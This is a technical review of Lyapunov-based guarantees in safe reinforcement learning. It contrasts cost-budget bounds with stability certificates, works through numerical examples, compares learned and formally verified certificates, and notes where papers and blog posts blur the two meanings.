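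Berkenkamp and colleagues use a value function as V in their pendulum experiment. They write that value functions are Lyapunov functions if the costs are strictly positive away from the target, and that this follows directly from the definition. Their policy minimises a discounted cost, but the identity they give, v(x) = r(x) + v(x′) with r as the cost, has no discount factor. They also conclude that v(x) ≤ v(x′), which appears to be a slip, because a positive cost makes v(x) larger than v(x′). With the inequality reversed, their remark holds for undiscounted costs under the conditions above. Discounted costs must also satisfy r(x) > (1 − γ)v(x).

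The slip doesn't undermine their safety theorem, because they call such functions "candidates" and their algorithm separately checks that V decreases before it certifies a region. A value function that rises would fail this check, and the certified region would be smaller or empty. The danger is greater for a method that assumes that V decreases because it is a value function.

For general nonlinear systems, a discount factor γ close enough to 1 restores most of the stability guarantee. In *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017) prove *semiglobal practical stability* for controls that minimise a discounted cost. Roughly, for any bounded set of starting states and any small region around the target, every run from the set enters the region and stays there if γ is close enough to 1. An earlier paper,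 *Stability of infinite-horizon optimal control with discounted cost*, compares this with the undiscounted problem, where the corresponding guarantee covers every starting state and gives convergence to the target itself. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, give conditions under which the system still converges to the target with discounting. For systems with random disturbances, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) prove recurrence, meaning that the system keeps returning to the region, in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*.

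None of this automatically applies to a safety budget. Postoyan and colleagues assume that the cost indicates whether the system is near its target, which a collision count usually doesn't. Their theorem also applies to controls that minimise the discounted cost, whereas a policy in a CMDP minimises something else, such as fuel, and only has to keep the constraint cost below a limit.

### When the stable quantity is a running total of violations

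In one method, stability and constraint satisfaction are closer than in any of these conversions, because the system that has to be stable is a count of the violations themselves. Neely (2014), in *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization*, considers limits on long-run averages, for instance a minimum average data rate for each user of a network that tries to save power. For a cost y(t) at step t and a limit c on its average, he defines a *virtual queue* Q that starts at 0 and follows the rule

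Q(t + 1) = max(Q(t) + y(t) − c, 0).

Each step adds the cost to the queue and removes the amount allowed per step, but the queue can't go below 0. Since Q rises by at least y(t) − c at each step, adding up over t steps gives

average of y ≤ c + Q(t)/t.

If Q(t)/t goes to 0, the long-run average meets the limit. Neely calls a queue *mean rate stable* if this holds for the expected value of Q(t). Stability of the queue therefore guarantees that the constraint is met, without the need for scaling or finding a level set.

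To keep the queue short, Neely uses half its square as a Lyapunov function, or half the sum of the squares if there are several constraints. At each step, his algorithm picks the action with the lowest value of

w × (ordinary cost) + Q × (constraint cost),

where w is a fixed weight. The longer the queue, the more the algorithm avoids constraint costs.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut at every step. The shortcut saves 1.8 units of fuel but has a constraint cost of 2, and the average cost must not exceed 0.5. The algorithm takes the shortcut whenever 1.8w > 2Q. With w = 1, it soon settles into taking one shortcut every four steps. Q never exceeds 2, so the average cost after 1,000 steps is at most 0.502. With w = 100, the algorithm takes the shortcut at each of the first 60 steps, incurring four times the permitted average cost, before it settles into the same pattern. Q reaches 91, so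 the bound after 1,000 steps is looser, at 0.591.

In general, a larger w brings the ordinary cost closer to the best possible value, but the constraint takes longer to hold. Neely proves that getting within a constant multiple of ε of the optimum takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many steps.

The bound on the average follows from simple algebra and holds for any system. The guarantee that the algorithm keeps Q stable is narrower because Neely assumes that the random event at each step, such as the quality of a wireless channel, is independent of everything before it, and that the available options depend only on this event. In reinforcement learning, the agent's earlier actions determine its present state, so his proof doesn't cover an agent that can put itself in a state with no good options.

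Queue stability also doesn't show where the physical system goes. With a limit of 0.1 on the average, the cart's two steps past the end of its track raise Q to 1.8, but the queue is empty again 18 steps later, so it is stable even though the cart left the track. The growing system is in its hazard at every step from 25 onwards, so its queue grows by 0.9 per step without limit. In some applications, though, Q is the physical quantity of interest. In one of Neely's examples, a base station has to send data to its users at least as fast as new data arrives. Q is the data waiting for a user, and the system's purpose is to keep it stable.

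The average in Neely's constraint is an expected value, like the total that L bounds. An earlier paper, *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization* (2010), extends the bounds to the averages in individual runs, with probability 1, if the random quantities don't vary too much. The long-run average in each run then stays within the limit, whereas a budget on the expected total allows some runs to exceed it if others stay far enough below. But because the limit is still on a long-run average, the robot could meet it even after hitting a person once or a thousand times.

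## What remains of each guarantee when the function is a trained network?

Both proofs require a one-step inequality to hold in every state, but a network trained on samples usually satisfies it only approximately. Small errors in a constraint Lyapunov function loosen the bound on cost by an amount we can calculate, but for a stability Lyapunov function, an error in a tiny part of the state space can stop the system from converging.

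### Errors in L add up along the run

Suppose that L misses its one-step condition by up to e(x) in state x:

L(x) + e(x) ≥ d(x) + E[L(x′)].

The substitution that proves the exact bound still works, but every step now contributes its error. For the start state, this gives

D(x₀) ≤ L(x₀) + Σ N(x) e(x),

where N(x) is the expected number of visits to x under the new policy. If e(x) is at most ε everywhere, the sum is at most ε times the expected length of a run. With ε = 0.01 and 200 steps, the errors add 2, so L(x₀) = 5 only guarantees an expected total of at most 7. With discounting, they add at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.99.

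Each error counts in proportion to how often the policy visits the state where it occurs. An error of 1, as large as the cost of a collision, adds only 0.01 if the robot visits that state once in 100 runs. An error of 0.01 at every step adds 200 times as much.

The visits that matter are those of the new policy, whereas the network learned L from the runs of earlier policies. In the example with two corridors, the budget is 0.5 and the correct value of L on the obstacle is 1.125. Suppose that the network gives 0.5 instead, because the baseline policy never goes there. The check at the junction becomes

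0.5 ≥ 0.375(1 − p) + 0.5p,

which holds for every p up to 1. The robot can now take the short corridor every time and hit the obstacle in every run, at twice the budget. The error on the obstacle is 0.5. It added nothing under the baseline policy, but it adds 0.5 under the new one. An optimiser makes this kind of failure more likely because it looks for cheap actions that pass the check, and actions pass most easily where the network underestimates the cost. Kushwaha and Biron list such distribution shift among the open problems for Lyapunov methods.

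### One small pocket can stop convergence

One example is a system on the number line that halves x at every step, except between 0.9 and 1.1, where x′ = x. With V(x) = |x|, the required decrease fails only in this pocket, which covers 1% of the interval from −10 to 10. But runs from 2, 4 and 8 all reach 1 and stay there, and in total 15% of the starting points in the interval end up in the pocket. The jumps at the pocket's edges don't cause this, since replacing them with steep ramps would leave the run from 2 unchanged. V never rises in this system, so its sublevel sets are still forward invariant and only convergence to 0 is lost.

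The same pocket would loosen the bound from a constraint Lyapunov function by only a limited amount. Suppose that each step in the pocket has a constraint cost of 0.01 and L stays constant there. In a 200-step run from 2, the system spends 199 steps in the pocket, so the bound rises by 1.99, an increase that is finite only because the run ends.

A limit on the worst error preserves more of the stability guarantee. Suppose that V would lose 10% of its value at each step if the network were exact, and that errors add at most 0.1:

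V(x′) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 0.1.

After n steps, V is at most 1 + 0.9ⁿ(V(x₀) − 1). If V starts at 10, this bound is about 1.05 after 50 steps. Once V is at or below 1, it stays there, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. The system therefore converges to the region where V ≤ 1 and is uniformly ultimately bounded in any slightly larger region.

In the pocket example, V should halve at each step but can exceed half its previous value by up to 0.55, so V(x′) ≤ 0.5V(x) + 0.55. The same calculation gives convergence to |x| ≤ 1.1, the outer edge of the pocket. But the average error over the interval is only 0.005, so a low average training loss would not reveal the problem.

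### Projecting a policy with a learned L

In *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (2020; preprint 2019), Chow, Nachum and colleagues applied constraint Lyapunov functions to robots with continuous actions, such as speed and turning rate. They trained neural networks for the policy and its costs, and used one of two projections to keep each policy update close to the budget.

*Parameter projection* limits how the weights of the policy network may change. The one-step condition should hold in every state, which gives infinitely many constraints, so Chow and colleagues replace them with a single average over sampled states. Slack in one state can then cancel a violation in another. This isn't necessarily harmful for a bound on average cost, which also adds up errors over visits, but the samples come from the old policy. Averaging also removes the check in each state that distinguished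 the Lyapunov method. With a constant auxiliary cost, the averaged condition is equivalent to the constraint in constrained policy optimization (CPO), an earlier method that doesn't use Lyapunov functions.

*Action projection* keeps a check in each state. A final layer of the policy network moves the proposed action just far enough to pass a linear approximation of the check. Suppose the baseline speed is 0.5, the network proposes 1.0, and the auxiliary cost allows a slack of 0.02. If L's estimate of future cost rises by 0.1 per unit of speed, the layer reduces the speed to 0.7, which is 0.2 above the baseline and uses all the slack (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). If the true slope is 0.15, the extra speed raises the estimate by 0.03, and the check fails by 0.01. With γ = 0.99, an error of this size at every step can raise the bound on discounted cost by as much as 1.

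Chow and colleagues made more cautious claims in the 2020 version of their paper than in the 2019 version. The 2019 abstract refers to "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction" at every policy update. The 2020 abstract replaces "guaranteeing" with "enforcing", and the paper states that the algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee" because they don't explicitly account for approximation error. Both versions correct the policy with a safeguard update that lowers the constraint cost, but this update doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

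The first tests used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, another had to run in a wide circle without leaving a safe area, and others had to collect objects while avoiding bombs. The results concern only average constraint cost, taken over 10 random seeds. The Lyapunov methods quickly brought this cost below the limit, while the unconstrained methods exceeded the limit and the Lagrangian method hovered around it. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and had fewer violations.

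In the second test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal it couldn't see, with a limit of 100 on the total impact energy of its collisions. The limit was meant to let the robot brush against a wall but not ram it. The Lyapunov methods had higher success rates than the alternatives, but every method ended with an average constraint cost above 100. Chow and colleagues attribute the excess to approximation error and randomness, and suggest that the limit may have been too strict.

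They then ran the action-projection policy on a real 150-kilogram robot in an office. It completed 12 tasks five times each, travelling about 500 metres in total, and they report that it avoided fixed obstacles and people. But even 60 runs without a collision would be consistent with a collision rate of almost 5% per run. When there was no clear path, the robot sometimes stopped, which they describe as the intended safety behaviour. Stopping is also consistent with L, which doesn't require the robot to reach its destination.

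### Stability certificates that researchers only sampled

A trained policy rarely comes with a function that decreases at every step. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) therefore weaken the condition. They add a neural-network correction to the policy's value function to form a function V, and require only that a weighted average of V over the next M steps is below its present value. For example, let M = 2, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If V is 1 now, 1.5 at the next step and 0.7 at the one after, the average is 0.86, so the state meets the condition even though V rises first.

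Averaging over several steps helps with discounted value functions, which may rise from one step to the next even when the system is stable. Long and colleagues use the system x′ = 2x + u, where x′ is the next state, u is the control and the cost is x² + u². The optimal controller stabilizes this system for every discount factor γ above 1/3. An earlier one-step method by Postoyan and colleagues certifies stability only for γ above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers that threshold to 0.623, and longer averages bring it closer to 1/3.

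They applied the method to reinforcement-learning policies that swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. The averaged condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart and pole. They excluded a small ball around the target from training and checking, because such policies often settle near the target rather than exactly at it.

These results are strong evidence, but they don't prove convergence. If the 10,000 states were a uniform random sample, we can be 95% confident that the condition fails on less than about 0.03% of the pendulum's state space. A region that small could still span about 10 degrees by 0.17 radians per second and contain an extra resting point. As *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out, empirical tests alone can't rule out failures.

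Model-free methods face a further obstacle because they learn without equations for the system. A formal check of V would need those equations or reliable bounds on the system's behaviour, and recorded data alone doesn't provide either. *MSACL* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) trains V on recorded multi-step sequences and uses it to steer the policy towards faster convergence. The method outperformed others on six simulated tasks, but the paper acknowledges that a neural-network V lacks the strict guarantees of traditional methods. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) also learns V from recorded data, including data from earlier policies. It calls the result a "stability certificate" and supports it with simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor.

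### Stability certificates that researchers formally verified

A formal check covers every state in a region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, build some of their networks so that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. For these networks, only the decrease needs checking. They divide the region into cells and put upper and lower linear bounds on the system's equations in each cell. An optimisation program then computes an upper limit on the change in V over the cell. If this limit is negative in every cell, V decreases throughout the region. Unlike Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid check, this method needs no margin for states between grid points.

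Even if V decreases throughout a square region, the whole square isn't necessarily a region of attraction, because a run might leave it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore look for a level set that fits inside. For their pendulum, where the square has an area of 576, the best type of network gave a level set with an average area of 132, and a plain quadratic V gave 60. But on a path-tracking task, once they had extended the check beyond the training region, the quadratic V had more than twice the certified area of the best network. Both systems have only two state variables.

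Long and colleagues also formally verified some controllers, including one for a quadrotor with six state variables. Averaging over three steps instead of requiring a decrease at each one raised the certified area for a pendulum from 43 to 90. But the certified level set may no longer be forward invariant. Every run that starts in it converges but may leave it on the way, as in the example where V rose from 1 to 1.5. A designer could therefore no longer rely on the level set to keep the system within a limit.

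In these checks, Long and colleagues used controllers they had trained together with V, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli used controllers they had trained first to imitate a standard linear controller and then to make V decrease. Neither group checked the reinforcement-learning policies from the sampled tests, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying such policies together with their learned certificates is still computationally difficult.

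Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that verifying a V made of linear pieces is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Their program splits the state space into the regions where V is linear and checks each one against the exact equations. It certified a two-joint robot arm with four state variables and an existing neural-network controller. Training and verifying V took about 53 minutes, and the final V had 3,010 regions. The program also certified epidemic models with up to ten variables and no neural-network controller.

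Failures confined to small regions also occur in practice. One candidate V for the arm failed in a single region, which Yarbrough and colleagues' program found in 13 seconds. A leading general-purpose verifier took 53 minutes to find it, and another found nothing within an hour.

Most formal checks also leave out a neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease in V is too small for the computer to confirm. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that solvers with a numerical tolerance may therefore guarantee convergence only outside this neighbourhood. Ledesma Martin and Pauli state that, under further conditions, their check can show that the system gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it converges to it. Yarbrough and colleagues leave out only states within 10⁻⁶ of the target, compared with roughly 10⁻⁴ to 0.1 for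 the other tools they tested.

### A certificate from the value function itself

Researchers could derive V from a policy's value function instead of training it separately. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for suitable rewards. In the simplest case, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in a target set that it never leaves after entering. If the policy reaches this set with probability 1 and within a bounded expected time, then 1/(1 − γ) minus the value function decreases on average at every step until the agent enters the set. Discounting doesn't prevent this decrease because the agent earns rewards only in the target set.

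The proof needs the exact value function. With γ = 0.99 and no noise, the certificate is 86.60 in a state 200 steps from the target and 86.47 one step later. A network that is off by 0.1 in opposite directions at these two states could hide the decrease or show one that doesn't exist. Abate and colleagues tested the theory on small grid worlds, where they could solve for the value function directly. They suggest certificates from learned value functions in large or continuous state spaces as future work.

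## What do methods that seek both guarantees prove?

Several methods train a policy both to respect constraints and to be stable. Their guarantees depend mainly on whether their conditions hold in every state or only in total over a run. A condition on the total is in effect another cost budget. Conditions that hold in every state can give both guarantees, but they may leave the agent with no permitted action.

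### Stability measured by the constraint cost

Han, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Control of Constrained Dynamic Systems*, object that Chow and colleagues' methods only keep a cumulative cost under a threshold. They write that "simply satisfying the safety constraints does not imply stability", and that slight disturbances can easily make such an agent violate its constraints. The robot that circles forever at no cost shows that they are right about stability. Their claim about disturbances needs experiments, but it is plausible because the budget applies only to the start state, and a push can move the robot to a state from which its expected cost is far above the budget.

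Their alternative is a new version of uniform ultimate boundedness. The usual version requires the state to end up close to an equilibrium. Han and colleagues instead use a constraint function c, whose value, the cost, is never negative and measures how unsafe a state is. The system is uniformly ultimately bounded with respect to c if, for some numbers b and η, the cost of every run that starts below b eventually falls to η or less and stays at or below η. The time this takes may depend on the starting cost, but all runs that start at or below a given cost must share the same time limit. For example, if a disturbance pushes a vehicle off the road, the vehicle has to return within a limited time and then stay on the road.

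The target is now the set of states with a low cost, so stability guarantees a return to safety but not convergence to a goal. In one task, a two-legged robot has to run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed of 2.7. If it runs in a straight line forever at 2.6, it is stable with respect to c, although its position grows without limit. The circling robot is also stable in this sense.

A system can also meet the definition and still leave the safe region for a while. Let the cost c be how far, in metres, the cart from the earlier example is past the end of its track. From the start (0, 1), its cost is 0, 1, 1 and then 0 forever. If the initial push is never larger than 1, the cart returns within a few steps from every start on the track, so it meets the definition, although a real cart would have fallen off. *Model Free Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantee* (Tian, 2019),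 an earlier thesis on the same approach, describes the aim as "strictly staying inside the safe region", which is a stronger requirement than ultimate boundedness.

### A stability condition that adds up to a budget

Han and colleagues' main theorem needs no model of the system. It assumes that the system's random behaviour settles into a single long-run distribution. A state counts as unsafe if c is at least η, and N is the last step at which a run has any chance of being in an unsafe state. The theorem requires a non-negative function L with two properties:

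- in every state, L lies between α₁c and α₂c, for some positive numbers α₁ and α₂
- on average over the first N steps, L falls by more than α₃c per step, where both L and c count as 0 in safe states.

The theorem then implies that the system is ultimately bounded with bound η, so no run is in an unsafe state after step N. It also implies that the expected cost at each step up to N is below α₂b/α₃ + η.

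Adding up the second condition over the N steps shows what it requires. The intermediate values of L cancel, as in the comparison theorem, and the last one is 0 because no run is unsafe after step N. This leaves

α₃ × (expected total cost in unsafe states) < expected starting value of L,

where safe starts again count as 0. The condition is therefore a budget on an expected total cost, which is the kind of constraint that Han and colleagues criticise. It is undiscounted, it ignores costs below η, and it allows more cost to runs that start in worse states.

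For example, let L = c, α₃ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, and suppose the cost starts at 1 and halves at every step. It is above 0.1 for four steps, and those four costs add up to 1.875. Half of that is about 0.94, which is below the starting value of 1, so the condition holds. But it also holds for a run with costs of 1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0, in which the cost rises from 0.2 to 0.7. With b = 1, the theorem limits the expected cost at each step to 2.1, more than twice the highest cost in either run.

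If every run starts in a safe state, the right-hand side is 0 and no policy can meet the strict inequality. One of the two algorithms in the paper uses "at most" instead of "less than". The condition then requires the probability of reaching an unsafe state to be 0, which is equivalent to a budget of 0. A constraint Lyapunov function with that budget gives the same guarantee.

The part about stability has to come from N being finite. If N is infinite, the average is taken over the long-run distribution, where the expected value of L is the same before and after a step. The average drop in L is then 0, so it can't exceed α₃c, which is never negative. The condition can therefore hold only if visits to unsafe states stop for good, which is what the theorem concludes. The logic is sound, but nobody can check the condition without already knowing that the visits stop.

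The algorithms avoid this problem by setting N to the last unsafe step in each recorded episode, which is finite because the episode ends. The growing system enters its hazard only after step 20, so the algorithms would find nothing to correct in 20-step episodes.

The requirement also excludes some well-behaved systems. One example is x′ = 0.5x + w, where w is Gaussian noise and large values of |x| are unsafe. The system stays near 0 almost all the time, but at every step it has a tiny chance of being in an unsafe state, so N is infinite and the condition fails for every L with a finite average.

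There is also a gap between the theorem and most of the experiments. In four of the five tasks with their main algorithm, Han and colleagues train L to approximate a discounted sum of future costs. But the theorem requires L to be at most α₂c, so L must be 0 wherever the present cost c is 0. When the cart is at the centre of its track but about to leave the track, its present cost is 0 and its future cost is positive, so no α₂ is large enough. A value function meets the requirement only if the policy never incurs a cost after being in a cost-free state.

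### Which constraint the experiments test

Han and colleagues set out to solve a problem that limits the expected cost at every step: E[c(xₜ)] ≤ d for all t. They call this a CMDP, although a CMDP usually limits the total cost over a run. Limiting the cost at each step has a clear advantage over limiting a discounted total, because a late violation counts as much as an early one. The growing system would violate this limit when it entered the hazard.

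The limit still applies to an average over runs. If c is 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and d is 0.025, a policy can meet the limit even if one run in 40 stays in the hazard forever. Such a policy does not make the system ultimately bounded. Ultimate boundedness with a small enough bound implies the limit on expected cost, but the limit does not imply ultimate boundedness. Solving this problem is therefore not equivalent to finding the best policy that makes the system ultimately bounded, although Han and colleagues describe it that way.

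They tested the method in simulation on five tasks:

| Task | Reward for | Limit | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Balancing the pole at position 6 | Position below 4 | 250 |
| Point robot | Following a circle with a radius of 15 m | At most 2.4 m to either side | 65 |
| Two-legged robot | Running fast | Speed below 2.7 | 200 |
| Four-legged robot | Running fast | Speed below 2.7 | 200 |
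| Quadrotor | Following a spiral | Height below 0.4 | 2,000 |

In every task, the reward encourages the agent to approach or exceed the limit. With 10 random seeds per task, the main algorithm learned safe policies on all five tasks and had almost no violations during training. A Lagrangian version of the same base algorithm failed to find a safe policy on some tasks. The second algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's data, also had roughly zero violations, with five seeds per task. CPO, an earlier method without Lyapunov functions, was unsafe on the cart and point-robot tasks even after training. CPO earned slightly more reward on three tasks but violated the limits much more often.

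These are good results on larger systems than most formal methods can handle. But Han and colleagues did not run the Lyapunov projections that Chow and colleagues had proposed for continuous control, although they took the two-legged task and the Lagrangian baseline from the same paper. The experiments therefore don't directly test Han and colleagues' criticism of those methods.

To test recovery from disturbances, they placed the cart at positions from 4 to 5, at or beyond its limit, and hit the point robot with impulses of magnitude 5 to 40. They ran ten trained policies for 500 episodes at each setting. Their method brought the robots back to the safe region more often than the Lagrangian one did, but they report the recovery rates only as curves. This supports the claim that their policies cope better with disturbances, at least on two simple systems. They point out that the policies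 can't recover from arbitrarily large pushes, because the guarantee covers only starting costs below b.

They also moved the cart's limit from 4 towards 0 in steps of 1. The reward fell as the safe region shrank, but the policy remained safe. With the limit at 0, the pole fell almost immediately.

### Adding the decrease of V to a constrained problem

In *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs*, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2021) require their policy to stay within its cost budget for every set of transition probabilities close to the estimated ones, because a simulator never matches the real system exactly. They also want the system to be stable, but they never prove both properties for the same policy.

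The algorithm weighs the constraint cost against the reward with a Lagrange multiplier. Russel and colleagues prove that it converges to a locally optimal policy under standard assumptions on step sizes and smoothness. Their results about the budget use no Lyapunov function.

The stability result uses a stability Lyapunov function V, which the designer has to supply. Russel and colleagues replace the constraint cost with the drop V(x) − V(x′) and require the expected total drop over a run to be at least β. They claim that, with probability 1, the system is then stable for β = 0 and converges to the target for β > 0. The drop requirement is the only constraint in this setting, so the result doesn't limit collisions or any other safety cost.

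The claim about stability doesn't follow either, because the constraint applies to the sum of the drops and not to each one. Without discounting, the intermediate values cancel and the sum is the starting value of V minus its final value. Suppose V starts at 10, and the system moves to a state with V = 9 and then circles forever at that level. The total drop is 1 over any number of steps, which satisfies the constraint with β = 1, but the system never reaches the target. The constraint also allows V to go from 10 to 50 and then to 9. The stability theorem requires V to fall at every step, which rules out both runs.

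For problems that do have a safety cost, such as obstacle avoidance, Russel and colleagues add the drop in V to the reward. This gives the agent a bonus for each step towards the target, which may help it learn faster. According to their theorem, an optimal policy for the changed reward is also optimal for the original one. The bonuses add up to V at the start minus V at the end, so this holds as long as V has the same value wherever a run can end. But a bonus that doesn't change which policies are optimal can't make them stable. If the best policy for the original reward circles forever, it remains optimal with the bonus.

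The paper refers to tests on three problem domains, but its main text gives no results from them.

### Two conditions in every state can conflict

A more direct way to get both guarantees is to allow the agent, at each step, only actions that lower V and also satisfy the condition for a barrier function h. If such an action exists in every state of a suitable level set and the agent always picks one, the system stays out of the hazard and converges to the target. In a system without noise, this holds for every run.

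Control engineers call the two functions a *control Lyapunov function* and a *control barrier function*, because each requires only that some action meets its condition. In reinforcement learning, methods often solve a small optimisation problem to replace the policy's proposed action with the closest one that meets both conditions before it reaches the system. Kushwaha and Biron report that combined methods have become the most active part of their field since 2022.

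Each function may allow some action in every state, yet in some states no action may satisfy both. Suppose that a robot has to reach the point (0, 0) and can move up to 0.5 metres per step. A thin wall runs from (3, −2) to (3, 2), and the robot is touching it at (3, 0), on the side away from the target. Let V be the squared distance from the target. Every step that lowers V goes through the wall, and every step along the wall or away from it raises V. No action both lowers V and avoids the wall, although the robot could reach the target by going around the wall.

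A common remedy is to allow violations of the condition on V by some amount, called the *slack*, but penalise them. The barrier condition stays strict. In front of the wall, the robot violates the condition on V least by standing still, since V then stays at 9 instead of rising. With a high enough penalty, the robot remains there forever, so the method keeps it safe but no longer guarantees convergence.

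Another remedy is to choose a better V, such as the length of the shortest path around the wall. At (3, 0), this V is 2 + √13, or about 5.6. Moving half a metre along the wall lowers it to about 5.1, so both conditions allow the same step. The conflict therefore came from the choice of V, not the task. But computing this V amounts to solving the navigation problem, which is hard for a system with complicated dynamics.

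Model errors make conflicts more likely because each condition then needs a safety margin. Suppose V allows any next position up to 2.3 and the barrier function allows any from 2.0 upwards. If the prediction can be off by 0.2 in either direction, the predicted position must be at most 2.1 for V and at least 2.2 for the barrier function, and no position meets both. According to Kushwaha and Biron, the main open problem for combined methods is whether both conditions can hold together when the model is uncertain.

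### One function for reaching a target and avoiding a hazard

In noisy systems, a single function can cover both requirements. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, define a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, which proves that the system reaches a target set without entering a hazard first, with probability at least p. For p = 0.9, it is a continuous function V with these properties:

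- V is at least 0 everywhere
- V is at most 1 in every start state
- V is at least 10 in every hazardous state
- outside the target set, wherever V is at most 10, its expected next value is at least ε lower, for some fixed ε > 0.

In general, the number 10 becomes 1/(1 − p). The method can't prove avoidance with probability 1, because 1/(1 − p) is then undefined.

The proof combines two arguments that also work separately. Until a run reaches the target or V reaches 10, V falls by at least ε per step on average, so one of these happens after at most 1/ε steps on average. By the supermartingale bound, V reaches 10 before the run reaches the target in at most 1/10 of runs. The other runs, at least 90%, reach the target without entering the hazard, because V is at least 10 there.

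The function V used by Žikelić and colleagues fits the definition of a constraint Lyapunov function if a run counts as finished when it reaches the target. Capping V at 10, dividing by 10 and setting the result to 0 in the target set gives a function that is at most 0.1 at the start, equals 1 in the hazard and never rises in expectation. These are the conditions for an L that limits the probability of entering a hazard to 0.1. Žikelić and colleagues consider CMDP methods, including that of Chow and colleagues, less suitable for safety-critical systems because the constraints hold only in expectation. This criticism therefore applies to budgets on the expected number of collisions, but not to budgets on the probability of entering a hazard.

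Their function adds to such an L the decrease by ε, which guarantees arrival at the target set. It reduces to the stochastic barrier certificate of Prajna and colleagues when there is no target set and ε = 0, and to the ranking supermartingale of Lechner and colleagues when there is no hazard and p = 1.

The guarantee ends when the system first reaches the target set. After that, the system may leave the set and even enter the hazard. This is fine for a robot that delivers a parcel, but not for a pendulum that has to stay upright. A designer who needs the system to stay in the target set has to prove this separately.

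The proof also needs the equations of the system, a limit on how sharply they change, and the distribution of the noise. The state space has to be closed and bounded, and the system must never leave it. Žikelić and colleagues train two neural networks, one for the policy and one for V. A separate program checks the conditions on a grid with a safety margin, much as Berkenkamp and colleagues did. If the program finds states where a condition may fail, the method adds them to the training data and makes the grid finer. Training and checking repeat until the check succeeds or three hours have passed.

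The table gives the highest probability verified for each of three systems. For the results under "Avoiding added afterwards", V was trained for arrival only, and what it implied about the hazard was worked out later. The runs in the last two columns started from a policy with a fifth of the usual initial training.

| System | Reaching and avoiding trained together | Avoiding added afterwards | Weak policy, only V trained | Weak policy, both trained |
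|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% | Failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% | Failed | Failed |
| Robot between two obstacles | 90.4% | Failed | Failed | 80.9% |

Training for both requirements together clearly works better than adding the hazard later. Training V only for arrival does nothing to make it high in the hazard, so it gives a poor bound on the probability of entering the hazard.

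The percentages are lower bounds, so the true probabilities may be higher. But a verified bound of 92.1% still allows the pendulum to fail in about one run in 13, which would be far too often for most machines that work near people.

All three systems have only two state variables, and two of the tasks are easy. In the linear system, the start states lie at most 0.05 from the edge of the target set, while the hazards are more than 1 away. The pendulum starts at most 17 degrees from upright, so it has to balance but not swing up. The robot task is the most convincing of the three, because the robot starts near the edge of its state space and has to reach a target in the centre, between the two obstacles.

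The results for weak policies matter to anyone who wants to certify an existing policy. With the policy fixed, the search for V failed on all three systems. Changing the policy as well produced a certificate for two of them. As with any failed guess for V, these failures don't show that the policies are unsafe.

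## Where do papers and surveys run the two meanings together?

When authors mix the two meanings, they usually place a true sentence where it suggests something false, or describe another paper's guarantee in stronger terms than that paper uses. They rarely state outright that a bound on expected cost proves stability. Some of the slips are harmless ambiguities, but others make a method look safer than it is. The examples here come from six works, too few to show how common the confusion is.

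### Cost bounds introduced through stability theory

Chow and colleagues introduce their cost bound through the stability of dynamic systems, but in the same paragraph they distinguish their use of Lyapunov functions for CMDP constraints from earlier uses in reinforcement learning. They describe those earlier uses as guaranteeing stability or re-entry into a region.

Meta AI's (2019) blog post about the same work leaves out this contrast. It introduces Lyapunov functions as a concept from control theory used "to analyze the stability of dynamical systems", then says the new algorithms use them to guarantee safety. Both statements are true, but a newcomer will probably conclude that the algorithms guarantee safety by proving stability. The post doesn't explain that L bounds an average cost. It also says an unsafe policy could harm people working near a robot, but a policy that hits one person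 in every 40 runs counts as safe if the budget is at least 0.025 collisions per run.

Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, build on Chow and colleagues' method. They write that control theorists use Lyapunov functions to show stability, and present the CMDP version as an "extension of this concept". That wording is misleading, because readers expect an extension to keep the original property, and L doesn't guarantee convergence. The shared name is legitimate because both functions are special cases of one drift inequality from the theory of Markov chains, but neither function's guarantee implies the other's.

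A misplaced citation can have the same effect. *Safe Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov Functions* (Zhang, 2024), a course project, has a paragraph on earlier research into the stability of systems controlled by a learning agent. One sentence accurately describes Chow and colleagues' method of constructing Lyapunov functions for CMDPs with a linear program, but because the paragraph is about stability, a reader will take the method for another way to prove stability.

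### Credit for solving a harder problem

Chow and colleagues complain that earlier authors had to craft their Lyapunov functions by hand. In a single sentence, they call designing such a function the main challenge of other Lyapunov methods and offer their linear program. The sentence is literally correct, because they claim only to construct functions for CMDP constraints. But the contrast suggests that the program also solves the design problem for the other methods.

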